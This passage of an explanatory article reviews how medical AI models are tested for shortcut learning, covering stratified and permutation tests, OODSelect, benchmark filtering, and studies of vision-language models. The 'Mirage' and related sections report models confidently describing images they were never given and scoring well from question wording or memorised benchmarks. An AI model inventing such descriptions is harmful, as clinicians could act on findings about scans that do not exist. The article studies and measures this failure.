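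A baseline can also be a simpler method that uses the same data. *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* describes forecasts based on national registry data on 3.5 million Swedish adults. A deep-learning model with 2,500 variables had an AUROC of 0.89 for fractures within a year, compared with 0.88 for a version with 35 variables. Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s, did about as well. A hospital could therefore choose a version that its staff can read and check.

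### Testing within groups that share the clue

A stratified test reveals the flaw in the hypothetical BRAF detector, just as it would in the earlier model that used only the hospital mark. The AUROC for MSI is 0.5 both among the 125 patients with the mutation and among the 875 without it, so the overall figure of 0.72 came entirely from the difference between the two groups.

The real networks showed a milder version of this. Their AUROC for MSI fell substantially when Dawood and colleagues tested patients with and without the BRAF mutation separately. Their AUROC for BRAF fell similarly when the researchers separated patients by MSI. Doctors use the presence of oestrogen receptors in a breast tumour to help decide on hormone treatment, and the networks predicted it much less accurately in tumours with a mutation in the gene CDH1.

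Dawood and colleagues combined these comparisons with permutation tests, which compare a real result with results from shuffled data. In one common version, the tester repeatedly shuffles the true answers among patients in the same group and recalculates the overall AUROC each time. This keeps the number of MSI cases in each group the same but removes any link between scores and answers within the group. For the invented model, every shuffle again gives 0.72, so the model has learned nothing about MSI beyond its association with BRAF. If the real AUROC is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the model has some further information, though that may come from another clue.

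Results for grade are harder to interpret. TP53 is a gene that normally stops damaged cells from dividing. In breast cancer, a model trained on all grades together predicted TP53 mutations with an AUROC of 0.84, while models trained and tested within a single grade scored about 0.73. Dawood and colleagues treat grade as a confounder, but a TP53 mutation may itself make a tumour look more abnormal. In that case, a high grade is partly an effect of the mutation and fair evidence for it, and comparing only tumours of the same grade removes that evidence. Each single-grade model also had fewer tumours to learn from, which could lower its score for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

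Performance gaps between groups can also have causes other than shortcuts, such as a disease being harder to see in one group. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a more direct test for radiology and dermatology models and found cases in which a shortcut was not responsible for unequal performance. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data reflect existing disparities.

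### Testing where the association is weaker or reversed

Tumour grade is reasonable evidence for a mutation only if the two are associated in the same way wherever doctors use the model. Dawood and colleagues trained a network on data from TCGA, a large American collection, to detect TP53 mutations in endometrial cancer. Among high-grade tumours, its AUROC was 0.70 in TCGA but 0.36 in a second collection, CPTAC, where reversing the network's ranking would have given better results.

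The researchers think the network failed because high-grade tumours were more likely than lower-grade ones to have TP53 mutations in TCGA, but less likely to in CPTAC. This is probably not the whole explanation, because every tumour in this comparison was high-grade, so the recorded grade could not have separated those with the mutation from those without it. The network may have responded to finer differences in how abnormal the tumours looked, or to something else that differed between the collections, such as staining.

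External validation can expose a failure, as it did for Epic's sepsis alert, but it can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose we test the BRAF detector from the invented example at a second hospital, where 120 of the 150 patients with MSI have the BRAF mutation, compared with 75 at the first. Its AUROC for MSI rises from 0.72 to 0.87, although the unchanged model still cannot detect MSI. Dawood and colleagues warn that scores at outside sites can rise or fall for this reason.

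Before choosing a test site, a tester should find out how often the clue and the label occur together there. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* argues on theoretical grounds that success on new data is a reliable sign of causal learning if the non-causal correlations in that data have reversed or become weak enough.

More sites do not help much if the clue works the same way at all of them. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports an experiment with images of digits whose colour hinted at the label. Models trained with standard methods did well on sets where colour pointed to the usual answer and poorly on a set where it pointed the other way. Adding another set with the usual hint left a wide gap between the worst and typical results, while adding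 one with a reversed hint made the gap much smaller.

A score might fall at a new site for reasons other than shortcuts. A different scanner may blur the real evidence, or the label may mean something slightly different. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* notes that laboratories define MSI by several methods, which sometimes disagree. A model can appear to fail only because the second site used another method.

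### The reviewers' objections

One reviewer asked whether the failures were peculiar to the networks Dawood and colleagues had chosen, since other researchers had reported good results from models that took many variables into account. In response, the researchers added tests with TITAN, a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks) pretrained on 330,000 slides paired with pathologists' reports. They used TITAN's description of each slide to train one model that predicted a single biomarker and another that predicted several together. These are the AUROCs for TP53 in endometrial cancer:

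| Model built on TITAN | TCGA, all tumours | TCGA, high-grade | CPTAC, all tumours | CPTAC, high-grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts one biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Predicts several together | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Both models did worse in CPTAC, so the problem was not limited to the original networks. The model that predicted several biomarkers lost much less accuracy than the single-biomarker model. Testing the single-biomarker model on the other collection reduced its accuracy far more than restricting the test to high-grade tumours did, which again suggests that something besides grade differed between the collections.

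Another reviewer suspected that differences between patient populations explained the results. The researchers repeated their breast cancer analysis with only the 717 White patients. The AUROC for oestrogen receptors was 0.85 in this group overall and 0.66 among those with grade 1 tumours, so differences in race do not explain the drop. The reviewer also asked whether there were too few training examples of each combination of mutations. The researchers largely agreed, saying that no current collection could come close to covering every combination.

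Reviewers also asked what use these models have when accurate molecular tests exist. The researchers suggest using the models to decide which patients to test first, or in research where further testing is impractical, but not to replace the molecular tests. The journal accepted the revised paper after hearing from only one of the three reviewers, who had called the original excellent, so the published file does not show whether the two more critical reviewers found the tests added in the revision convincing.

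### Changing one clue and nothing else

A more direct test is to change the clue. For example, a laboratory can scan the same glass slides on two scanners. Both scans show the same tumours, so if the model's output changes by more than it does between repeat scans on one scanner, the change of scanner is responsible. With X-rays, a tester can paste one hospital's marker onto another hospital's images. The size of the change in output shows how heavily the model relies on the clue.

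Edited cases can be unrealistic, as some altered records were when Lighthouse Reports tested Rotterdam's fraud model. A clumsy edit to an image may change a model's output because the edited image looks unlike anything in its training data. To check for this, the tester can make an equally clumsy edit that leaves the clue intact, such as cutting out a hospital's marker and pasting it back into the same image.

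If the output stays the same, the model does not rely on the clue in the form the tester changed, but it may still get the same information another way. For example, the network that Zech and colleagues tested could still have identified the hospital with the marker covered. Some testers go further and remove the whole image, mainly with models that also take text as input.

For biomarkers, this test is often impossible, because nobody can remove a BRAF mutation from a patient's tumour without changing the rest of the tissue. The nearest substitute is another stratified test, which compares tumours that differ in BRAF status but match in MSI status, grade and hospital. It works only if enough such tumours exist.

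### Accuracy on the line

A good average score at one outside site can seem like enough evidence, and a large study of image classifiers appeared to support relying on averages. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on data from elsewhere, on scales that stretched differences near 0% and 100%. The points usually fell close to a straight line.

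The fit was often very close. For 219 models that classified everyday photographs, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected test set. For 162 models that classified satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. Old and new kinds of model mostly fell on the same line, and longer training or more data moved a model along it. Most models lost accuracy on the new data, but their ranking by accuracy stayed roughly the same.

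If the models that did best on familiar data always did best elsewhere too, a hospital could choose a model by its results on familiar data alone. Some researchers also took this pattern as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare, since a model that used one to gain accuracy on familiar data should lose accuracy elsewhere. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, MIT researcher Olawale Salaudeen describes a related assumption, that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

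Miller and colleagues had found an important exception. They took models that detect breast cancer in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data and used different staining and imaging methods. Models that were 95% accurate on familiar slides were between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% accurate at the new hospital. A buyer could not tell from accuracy on familiar slides which model would work there.

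*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on new data comes from the choice of test data. In many popular benchmarks, the shortcuts that work in the training data also work well enough in the test data, so these benchmarks cannot show what happens when a shortcut fails.

### Finding failures inside a good average

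Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, went further and looked for failures inside the benchmarks' own test data. Their method, OODSelect, searches for cases on which the models that did better at home do worse. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on data from one setting, and measure their accuracy on new data from the same setting.
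2. Run every model on every case from a second setting, and record which cases each model gets right.
3. Choose a number of cases, *S*, and search for the *S* cases that make the correlation between the two accuracies as low as possible.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

Trying every possible subset would take too long, so the search gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to minimise

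corr(home accuracy, accuracy on the weighted cases) + λ(*S* − total weight)²

The second term, whose strength depends on λ, keeps the total weight close to *S*. The researchers counted a relation as reversed if the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Test data from the second setting | Cases | Largest subset with a reversed relation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
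| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The chest X-ray task was to decide whether an image showed any abnormality. The correlation was 0.85 across all the test images but −0.99 in a subset of 30,000. Someone who looked only at the average would have seen better models doing better and missed the patients for whom they did worse.

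Salaudeen and colleagues anticipated the concern that a search through so many cases will always find a subset with the desired property. If the subsets were flukes of the models used in the search, the reversal should have disappeared in other models, but it persisted, even in models with different kinds of architecture. Random subsets kept a positive correlation. Searches for subsets of different sizes also tended to pick the same cases.

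These checks do not rule out errors in the labels. If an X-ray of a healthy patient is labeled "abnormal", a better model is more likely to call it normal and be marked wrong. A search for cases where better models do worse will collect such errors, and the pattern will hold for other models too. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that label errors do not explain their results, because the correlation was near zero in the subsets that models most often got wrong. But for some of the X-ray subsets, it was as low as −0.44.

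The sizes of the subsets can also give an exaggerated impression, because a correlation reveals the direction of a relation but not how much accuracy changes. Suppose a weaker and a stronger model each examine 1,000 patients:

| Patients | Weaker model correct | Stronger model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 on whom the stronger model does worse | 60 | 40 |
| 600 whom both models always get right | 600 | 600 |
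| 300 on whom the stronger model does better | 150 | 270 |
| All 1,000 | 810 | 910 |

A search could combine the top two rows and show that the stronger model does worse on a group making up 70% of patients. Its accuracy on those 700 patients is lower, at 91.4% compared with 94.3%, but 100 of them account for the whole difference. Nobody knows how much of the 77% for chest X-rays consists of cases that contribute nothing to the difference.

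In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A negative correlation supports a weaker claim, that models with better averages tend to do worse on the subset as a whole. Salaudeen and colleagues are also more cautious in the abstract published in the conference proceedings, where they say that accuracy on the line *can* result from pooling different kinds of cases, a claim the experiments support well.

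A hospital can act on such a subset only if it knows which patients belong to it. In the X-ray data, 68% of the selected cases had a label for less common conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% of all cases. That difference is too small to identify the patients at risk. The researchers checked their subsets on new models but not on new patients, so a subset is best treated as a source of hypotheses. A radiologist could look through it, suggest what the cases have in common, and test the model on new patients with that feature.

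OODSelect did not find reversed relations in general vision-language models that were not trained on these tasks, and their correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against reading this as robustness, because either both settings were new to these models or the models had already seen the public test images during training.

### What a tester can afford

Few hospitals can train thousands of models, but most can run a baseline and a few stratified tests. These tests are limited mainly by the number of patients in each group. In the invented colorectal example, 125 of the 1,000 patients have the BRAF mutation, of whom 75 have MSI and 50 do not. If a model has an AUROC of 0.75 in this group, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.08. Dividing the group equally among three tumour grades leaves about 25 patients with MSI and 17 without in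 each, and the margin grows to about 0.15. The true value could be anywhere from 0.60 (nearly useless) to 0.90 (very good).

Adding more of the common cases helps only a little. The margin is about 0.15 with 20 positive and 20 negative cases, and still about 0.13 with 20 positive and 200 negative cases. With 100 of each, it would fall to 0.07. A tester with a limited budget should therefore look for the rare combinations, such as tumours with MSI but no BRAF mutation, rather than simply collect more patients. Dawood and colleagues recommend calculating the sample size needed for each group in advance and, where possible, enrolling patients in whom the linked biomarkers vary independently.

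They also advise choosing the groups before seeing any results. Someone who tests 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold will on average get one false alarm even if the model works equally well in all of them. With small groups, the opposite mistake is just as likely, because a real failure can easily be mistaken for chance. Finding "no significant difference" between two groups of 20 patients is very weak evidence that the model is safe for both.

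If there is money for more outside testing, several different test sets are better than one large one. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven outside datasets. One model was right 86.0% of the time on one dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. After adjusting for how well each model did on familiar data, the researchers found that doing better than expected on one outside dataset sometimes went with doing better on a second and sometimes with doing worse, depending on the model.

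Unrecorded confounders are the hardest to deal with, and thinking of more possible clues may not be enough. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva built a dataset without any spurious correlation they could think of between features people can name, and classifiers still did worse on new kinds of data than on familiar ones.

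A hospital can reduce this risk with little effort by recording the scanner, department, date and staining batch for every case from the start, even if nobody suspects them yet. It can also run the model on its own incoming patients for a few months without showing doctors the output, and compare the predictions with later test results. If a biomarker is too rare for the hospital to collect enough cases, it is safer to use the model to prioritize patients for the molecular test, still test everyone else, and base treatment on the test results.

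## Testing language models and models that read images

The tests described so far suit a model that has one task and training data an auditor can examine. General models need different tests. A *language model* learns to predict the next word by training on a vast amount of text. A *vision-language model* also accepts images, so a doctor can give it an X-ray and ask about it in ordinary words.

Developers of the leading models don't disclose most of their training data, so outsiders cannot search it for clues as Drenkow and colleagues searched the skin images. Researchers compare models using standard sets of questions called *benchmarks*. They usually publish these on the internet, where developers collect training text, so the training data may also include both the questions and the answers.

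The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. For example, asking what type of fracture an X-ray shows tells the model that there is a fracture. Language models can give reasons for their answers, but the reasons are as fluent for wrong answers as for right ones. A confident explanation is not evidence that the answer is right, whether or not it reflects how the model reached that answer, and physicians sometimes follow a chatbot's wrong advice.

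Testers can avoid some of these problems by changing the model's input and checking whether its answer changes as it should. The simplest change is to leave out the image.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, in 20 categories that ranged from chest X-rays to licence plates, and gave them to models without including any pictures. The models were all from 2025 and included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers did not tell the models that the pictures were missing. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing pictures more than 60% of the time. The researchers call such a description a *mirage*.

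GPT-5 wrote a radiology report on a chest X-ray that did not exist and found no abnormality. When asked what tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with textbook details. When the researchers added a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models still described missing images as if they could see them 90% to 100% of the time.

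Those figures come from the programming interfaces that companies use to build models into their software. In the chat applications, the models pointed out the missing image more often. But adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" made them more likely again to respond as if an image were there, and a hospital's software could easily send a similar line after a failed upload.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing the images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model diagnosed disease more often in total, including heart attacks and melanoma. A failed upload could therefore lead to an urgent referral.

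### High scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues then gave four models the questions from six benchmarks, with and without the images. They define a *mirage score* as

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

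The ratio makes the problem look larger than it is because it counts lucky guesses. VQA-RAD, one of the benchmarks, covers radiology images, and the researchers used only its yes-or-no questions. A model that got 70% right with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the images and 43.8% without, which is also a ratio of 71%. Random guessing would get 20% right, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 57%, which is still large for questions about images.

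The paper also states that in every case, adding images raised a model's accuracy by less than the accuracy it had reached without them. But by the paper's own counts, Gemini 3 Pro got 32% right on MicroVQA without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 percentage points. The counts may come from a separate run, which could explain the mismatch.

The most striking result concerns ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 questions on chest X-rays. The researchers trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers. On questions held back from the public, it beat every leading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its developers had released it about nine months before the benchmark appeared, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

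This shows that the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options contains enough clues for a top score. The leading models had not had the same training, so they may not have used those clues. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions either. For a hospital, a high score on ReXVQA is therefore not evidence that a model can read X-rays.

### Telling the model to guess, and filtering the questions

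To find questions that a model can answer without the image, benchmark designers often tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method finds too few of them. On all three benchmarks they tried, GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it to guess than when they left out the image without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it scored lower in 23, higher in five and the same in two.

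The researchers suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as though an image were there, and answers more conservatively when it is told to guess, but they did not examine the model's internal workings. Their instruction to guess also asked for a written reason, so mentioning the missing image was not the only difference between the two prompts.

Their remedy, B-Clean, filters an existing benchmark. The tester runs every model without the images, removes each question that any model got right, and then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images included. With three models, this removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

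| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1, all questions | GPT-5.1, filtered | Gemini 3 Pro, all questions | Gemini 3 Pro, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% | 15.4% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% | 41.1% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering. The scores do not measure how well a model reads images, partly because the filter removes many sound questions by luck. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. The filter also tends to keep questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing on MicroVQA. Filtering had only a modest effect on how the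 models compared. Rankings changed on two benchmarks, where GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were within about two points of each other after filtering, swapped second and third place. Gemini 3 Pro came first every time.

Filtering a benchmark's questions cannot prevent later memorisation, since future models may train on any that remain public. When researchers told Gemini 3 Pro which benchmark it was answering, its accuracy without images rose, which suggests that it had already learned some of the benchmark's patterns. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) avoids this problem by using Spain's medical residency exam, including a sitting held after the tested models were released. The study runs the questions about images three times, with the right image, with no image and with a different image.

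### Why training permits mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the loss function. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The least extra loss that a model incurs by ignoring the image is

H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

H is uncertainty in bits, as in G-AUDIT's formula for utility, so this is how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the answer to "Is there a collapsed lung?" is "no" for 90% of the training images. The question alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so even reading the images perfectly can remove at most 0.47 bits. If the answers were evenly split between "yes" and "no", it could remove a full bit. The more predictable the answers are, the less training rewards a model for using the image.

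Ordinary training data also pair every question with a suitable image. Training therefore never penalises a model for describing an image when the image is missing or wrong, and the model tends to respond as if it had received a suitable one.

An experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, supports this account. Before extra training, the model produced mirages in 45% of cases where the image was blank or wrong. Further training on questions with the right images raised this rate to 96%. When the researchers added blank and wrong images and trained the model to decline to answer in those cases, the rate fell to 6%, but the model also failed to answer 22% of questions with valid images. Human reviewers found that the software used to classify the responses overcounted mirages, so the true rates are probably lower, but the overcounting is unlikely to explain such large changes.

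After the researchers' full training procedure, which adds an earlier stage, the same model almost never produced mirages when given a blank image, but did so 24% of the time when given the wrong image of the right type, such as another patient's X-ray. A hospital should therefore test how a model handles mixed-up images as well as missing ones.

Mirages may also have more than one cause. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) distinguish *textual biases*, where a model gets the answer from the wording and ignores the image, from *spurious images*, where the wording is not enough and the model internally represents visual content that isn't there. They tested two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, rewording each question several times and labelling a response "mirage-like" if it stayed nearly the same without the image. They then trained simple classifiers to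 recognise these responses from the model's internal activity.

The classifiers worked best on VQA-RAD, where they were right 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 57% to 68% on two benchmarks with more informative questions. The researchers also measured how far the wording helps a model:

log *p*(correct answer | question) − log *p*(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, this averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, so the wording made the right answer seem more likely. On VQA-RAD it averaged −0.41, yet the model still produced mirages. The researchers infer that something other than the wording caused many of them.

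They call the distinction a hypothesis, and the labels can be wrong. A model that reads an image correctly may happen to give the same answer without it, and the method would label that response mirage-like. If the distinction holds, removing clues from the wording of questions will reduce textual biases but not affect spurious images.

### Medical questions with altered inputs

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on questions from two medical journals. They changed the questions in several ways, including removing the images. Without images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. Many of the *JAMA* questions can be answered from their written description of the patient,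 so a high score without the images is not always a fault.

To rule that out, the researchers picked 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would get about 20% right. GPT-5 got 37.7% right without the image and 66.3% with it. GPT-4o, an older model, got only 3.4% without the image because it usually declined to answer. Ranking the models by accuracy without the image would put GPT-4o last, even though a doctor would want a model to decline when the image is missing.

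The researchers then changed the answer options for the same questions:

- Putting the options in a different order reduced GPT-5's accuracy without images from 37.7% to 32.0%. With images, it rose from 66.3% to 70.9%.
- Replacing all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions reduced its accuracy without images to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. With images, it rose to 90.9%.

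The results for reordering are weak evidence because the fall amounts to only 10 questions and the rise to 8. Gu and colleagues say the rise may be random. The fall is about the same size, so it may be random too, although every model they tested showed a fall. The results for replacing the options are more convincing. Many of the questions are little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so without an image the model must have been using clues in the original set of options. It may have memorized the set from the published question, or learned how examiners choose plausible wrong answers.

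In the last of these tests, the researchers replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The models still chose the answer that matched the new image about half the time, whereas a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero. So these models do use images, though not reliably enough for a diagnosis. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to brittle reliance on familiar pairs of images and answers, but acknowledge that some of the new images may also have been harder to read.

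### Sentence structure as a clue

A model that receives only text can also rely on a clue unrelated to meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied one such clue, the order of parts of speech (such as adverb, verb and noun) in a sentence. A model correctly answers "France" when asked "Where is Paris located?", but it may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same order of parts of speech but makes no sense.

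To see whether models learn to depend on structure, the researchers trained OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on 21,606 facts. Each subject area, such as places or creative works, had its own sentence structures. They then asked for the same facts in the usual structure and in one from another subject. These are the shares of correct answers for the largest model:

| Wording of the prompt | Usual structure | Another subject's structure |
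|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Key words replaced by opposites | 93% | 56% |
| Same meaning, new structure | 84% | 50% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |

Replacing key words with their opposites barely changed the model's accuracy, but using a structure from another subject cut it by more than half. Smaller versions of the model showed the same pattern. Structure alone was not enough, because the model usually answered incorrectly when the words were random, unlike in the example about Paris.

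Evidence about commercial models is weaker. When judging whether a message was positive or negative, GPT-4o was 69% accurate with structures it appeared to associate with the task and 36% accurate with others. But the researchers could not see its training data, so they identified the associated structures by checking which ones it answered correctly. Any model sensitive to wording would do better on structures chosen this way. The researchers also did not test models that reason step by step before answering, as many newer ones do.

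The risk is that a model tested on textbook questions will be used on hurried notes and patients' own messages. A tester can have staff rewrite a few hundred real cases in those styles, without changing the medical facts, and count how often the model's answer changes.

### Accurate orbits and a wrong law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts data accurately has discovered the law behind the data. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a small model of the kind used for language, with 109 million adjustable weights, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

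Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers trained the model a little further, to predict this force, and used software to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They did this for five sets of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was

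*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))

which includes neither the distance nor the second mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was possible.

They also devised a general test that repeatedly trains a model on small artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the system, such as the position of the pieces in the board game Othello. A model that has learned the state should treat two inputs alike if they lead to the same state and differently if they don't. Models trained on Othello almost always predicted legal moves but did poorly on the test. When asked to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong one that allowed the same next moves, so they had learned little beyond what the original task required.

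The orbit model would still be a good choice for forecasting where planets will be, but it would mislead a researcher who wanted to publish a law or an engineer who wanted to know the force on a spacecraft. Its results show that a model can predict almost perfectly without having learned any consistent law. The model was small and trained only on orbits, so these results do not establish what a large general model would do.

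### Results for models released in 2026

Newer models still give many correct answers without the image, but the amount varies greatly with the task. Ahmed and colleagues put 4,751 questions to five models, with and without images. Three were from 2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and two from 2025 (Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-VL-72B). These are the averages across the five:

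| Task | Correct without image | Correct with image |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12% | 89% |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9% | 84% |
| Radiology images (VQA-RAD) | 31% | 67% |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 61% | 74% |
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | 57% | 60% |
| Expert medical questions (MedXpertQA) | 41% | 43% |

The models clearly read documents, because they could not have scored 89% otherwise. On the expert medical questions, the image added almost nothing to their scores. Each model counts equally in these averages, but GPT-5.5's figures rest on only 805 questions, because it returned a blank response to 79% of the questions without an image and 38% of those with one. A limit on answer length may have cut it off, so the blanks are not evidence that it detected the missing images.

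The same data show how much lucky guesses inflate the number of questions the B-Clean filter removes. For 61% of the multiple-choice questions, at least one of the five models answered correctly without the image. If all five had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on 70%. The figure for the models was 17.5% on open questions, where guessing rarely works.

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates between 57% and 75% in 14 vision-language models. A separate program cut this to about 6% or 7% by checking whether the image fit the question before releasing the answer. Some developers now test for the problem themselves. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, describes 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled blanks. A buyer can ask any developer for its results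 on such a test.

Models also tend to give a familiar answer when the image has changed. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language models often answer questions about classic optical illusions correctly, then repeat the same answer after someone inverts the features that create the illusion, a change that people notice at once.

Two medical benchmarks show a related gap between text and images. In *MedBench v5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and other leading models had similar scores on clinical text, but the best model averaged only about 50 points on tasks with images. *MedRealMM* (2026) compared 19 models on real online consultations that included patients' images, and the original physician's reply ranked first. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more of the criteria for a good reply than the physician did, but also made more penalized errors.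 Low scores like these do not prove that models use shortcuts, since a model may use an image but misread it.

Changes to the text can still alter a model's answers. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) added contradictions to 40 case descriptions. In five of them, GPT-5 reversed a correct judgement while Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max stayed correct.

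UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a benchmark that includes pairs of cases identical except for the patient's sex, race or ethnicity. Sixteen models predicted risk of death or cost of care, and a pair counted as a success if the prediction was the same for both cases. The average score for race was 0.11 out of 1, and no model scored above 0.5. Some of the differences in prediction may be accurate, since men and women differ in their risk of death and American health systems have spent less on Black patients. But a hospital that uses such predictions to allocate care needs to know that they change with race alone.

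### Answers that a computer can check

The strongest evidence that these models do more than match patterns comes from mathematics. In 2026, AI models proved major theorems that nobody had proved before, and computers checked the proofs. The models therefore cannot have copied the proofs from their training data. Gu and colleagues also found that newer models did better than older ones on medical questions even under the study's altered conditions, so part of the progress on benchmarks is real.

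Yet mathematicians can accept these proofs without deciding whether the model understands mathematics. When a proof is written in a proof-checking language such as Lean, a small program tests whether each step follows from the rules and the earlier steps. The program rejects any proof with an invalid step, including one that came from a spurious pattern, and the test is the same whether the model used a shortcut, a half-remembered argument or thousands of failed guesses.

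The checker also makes an unreliable model useful. If only one attempt in 1,000 gives a valid proof, 10,000 attempts will give about ten, and the checker will find them. A diagnostic model that is right 95% of the time is far more reliable, but it will misdiagnose about 50 of every 1,000 patients, and nobody can tell from its answers which ones.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. A model could correctly prove a statement that leaves out an important case, much as a model can accurately predict the cost of care when the user wanted to know about illness. But experts can read a theorem's statement and definitions before accepting it, and the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

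A diagnosis or a risk score can't be checked in a comparable way when someone has to act on it. Whether it is correct depends on facts about the patient's body or the future that can't be deduced from an X-ray. How long people must wait for a check, and what it can establish, depend on the output.

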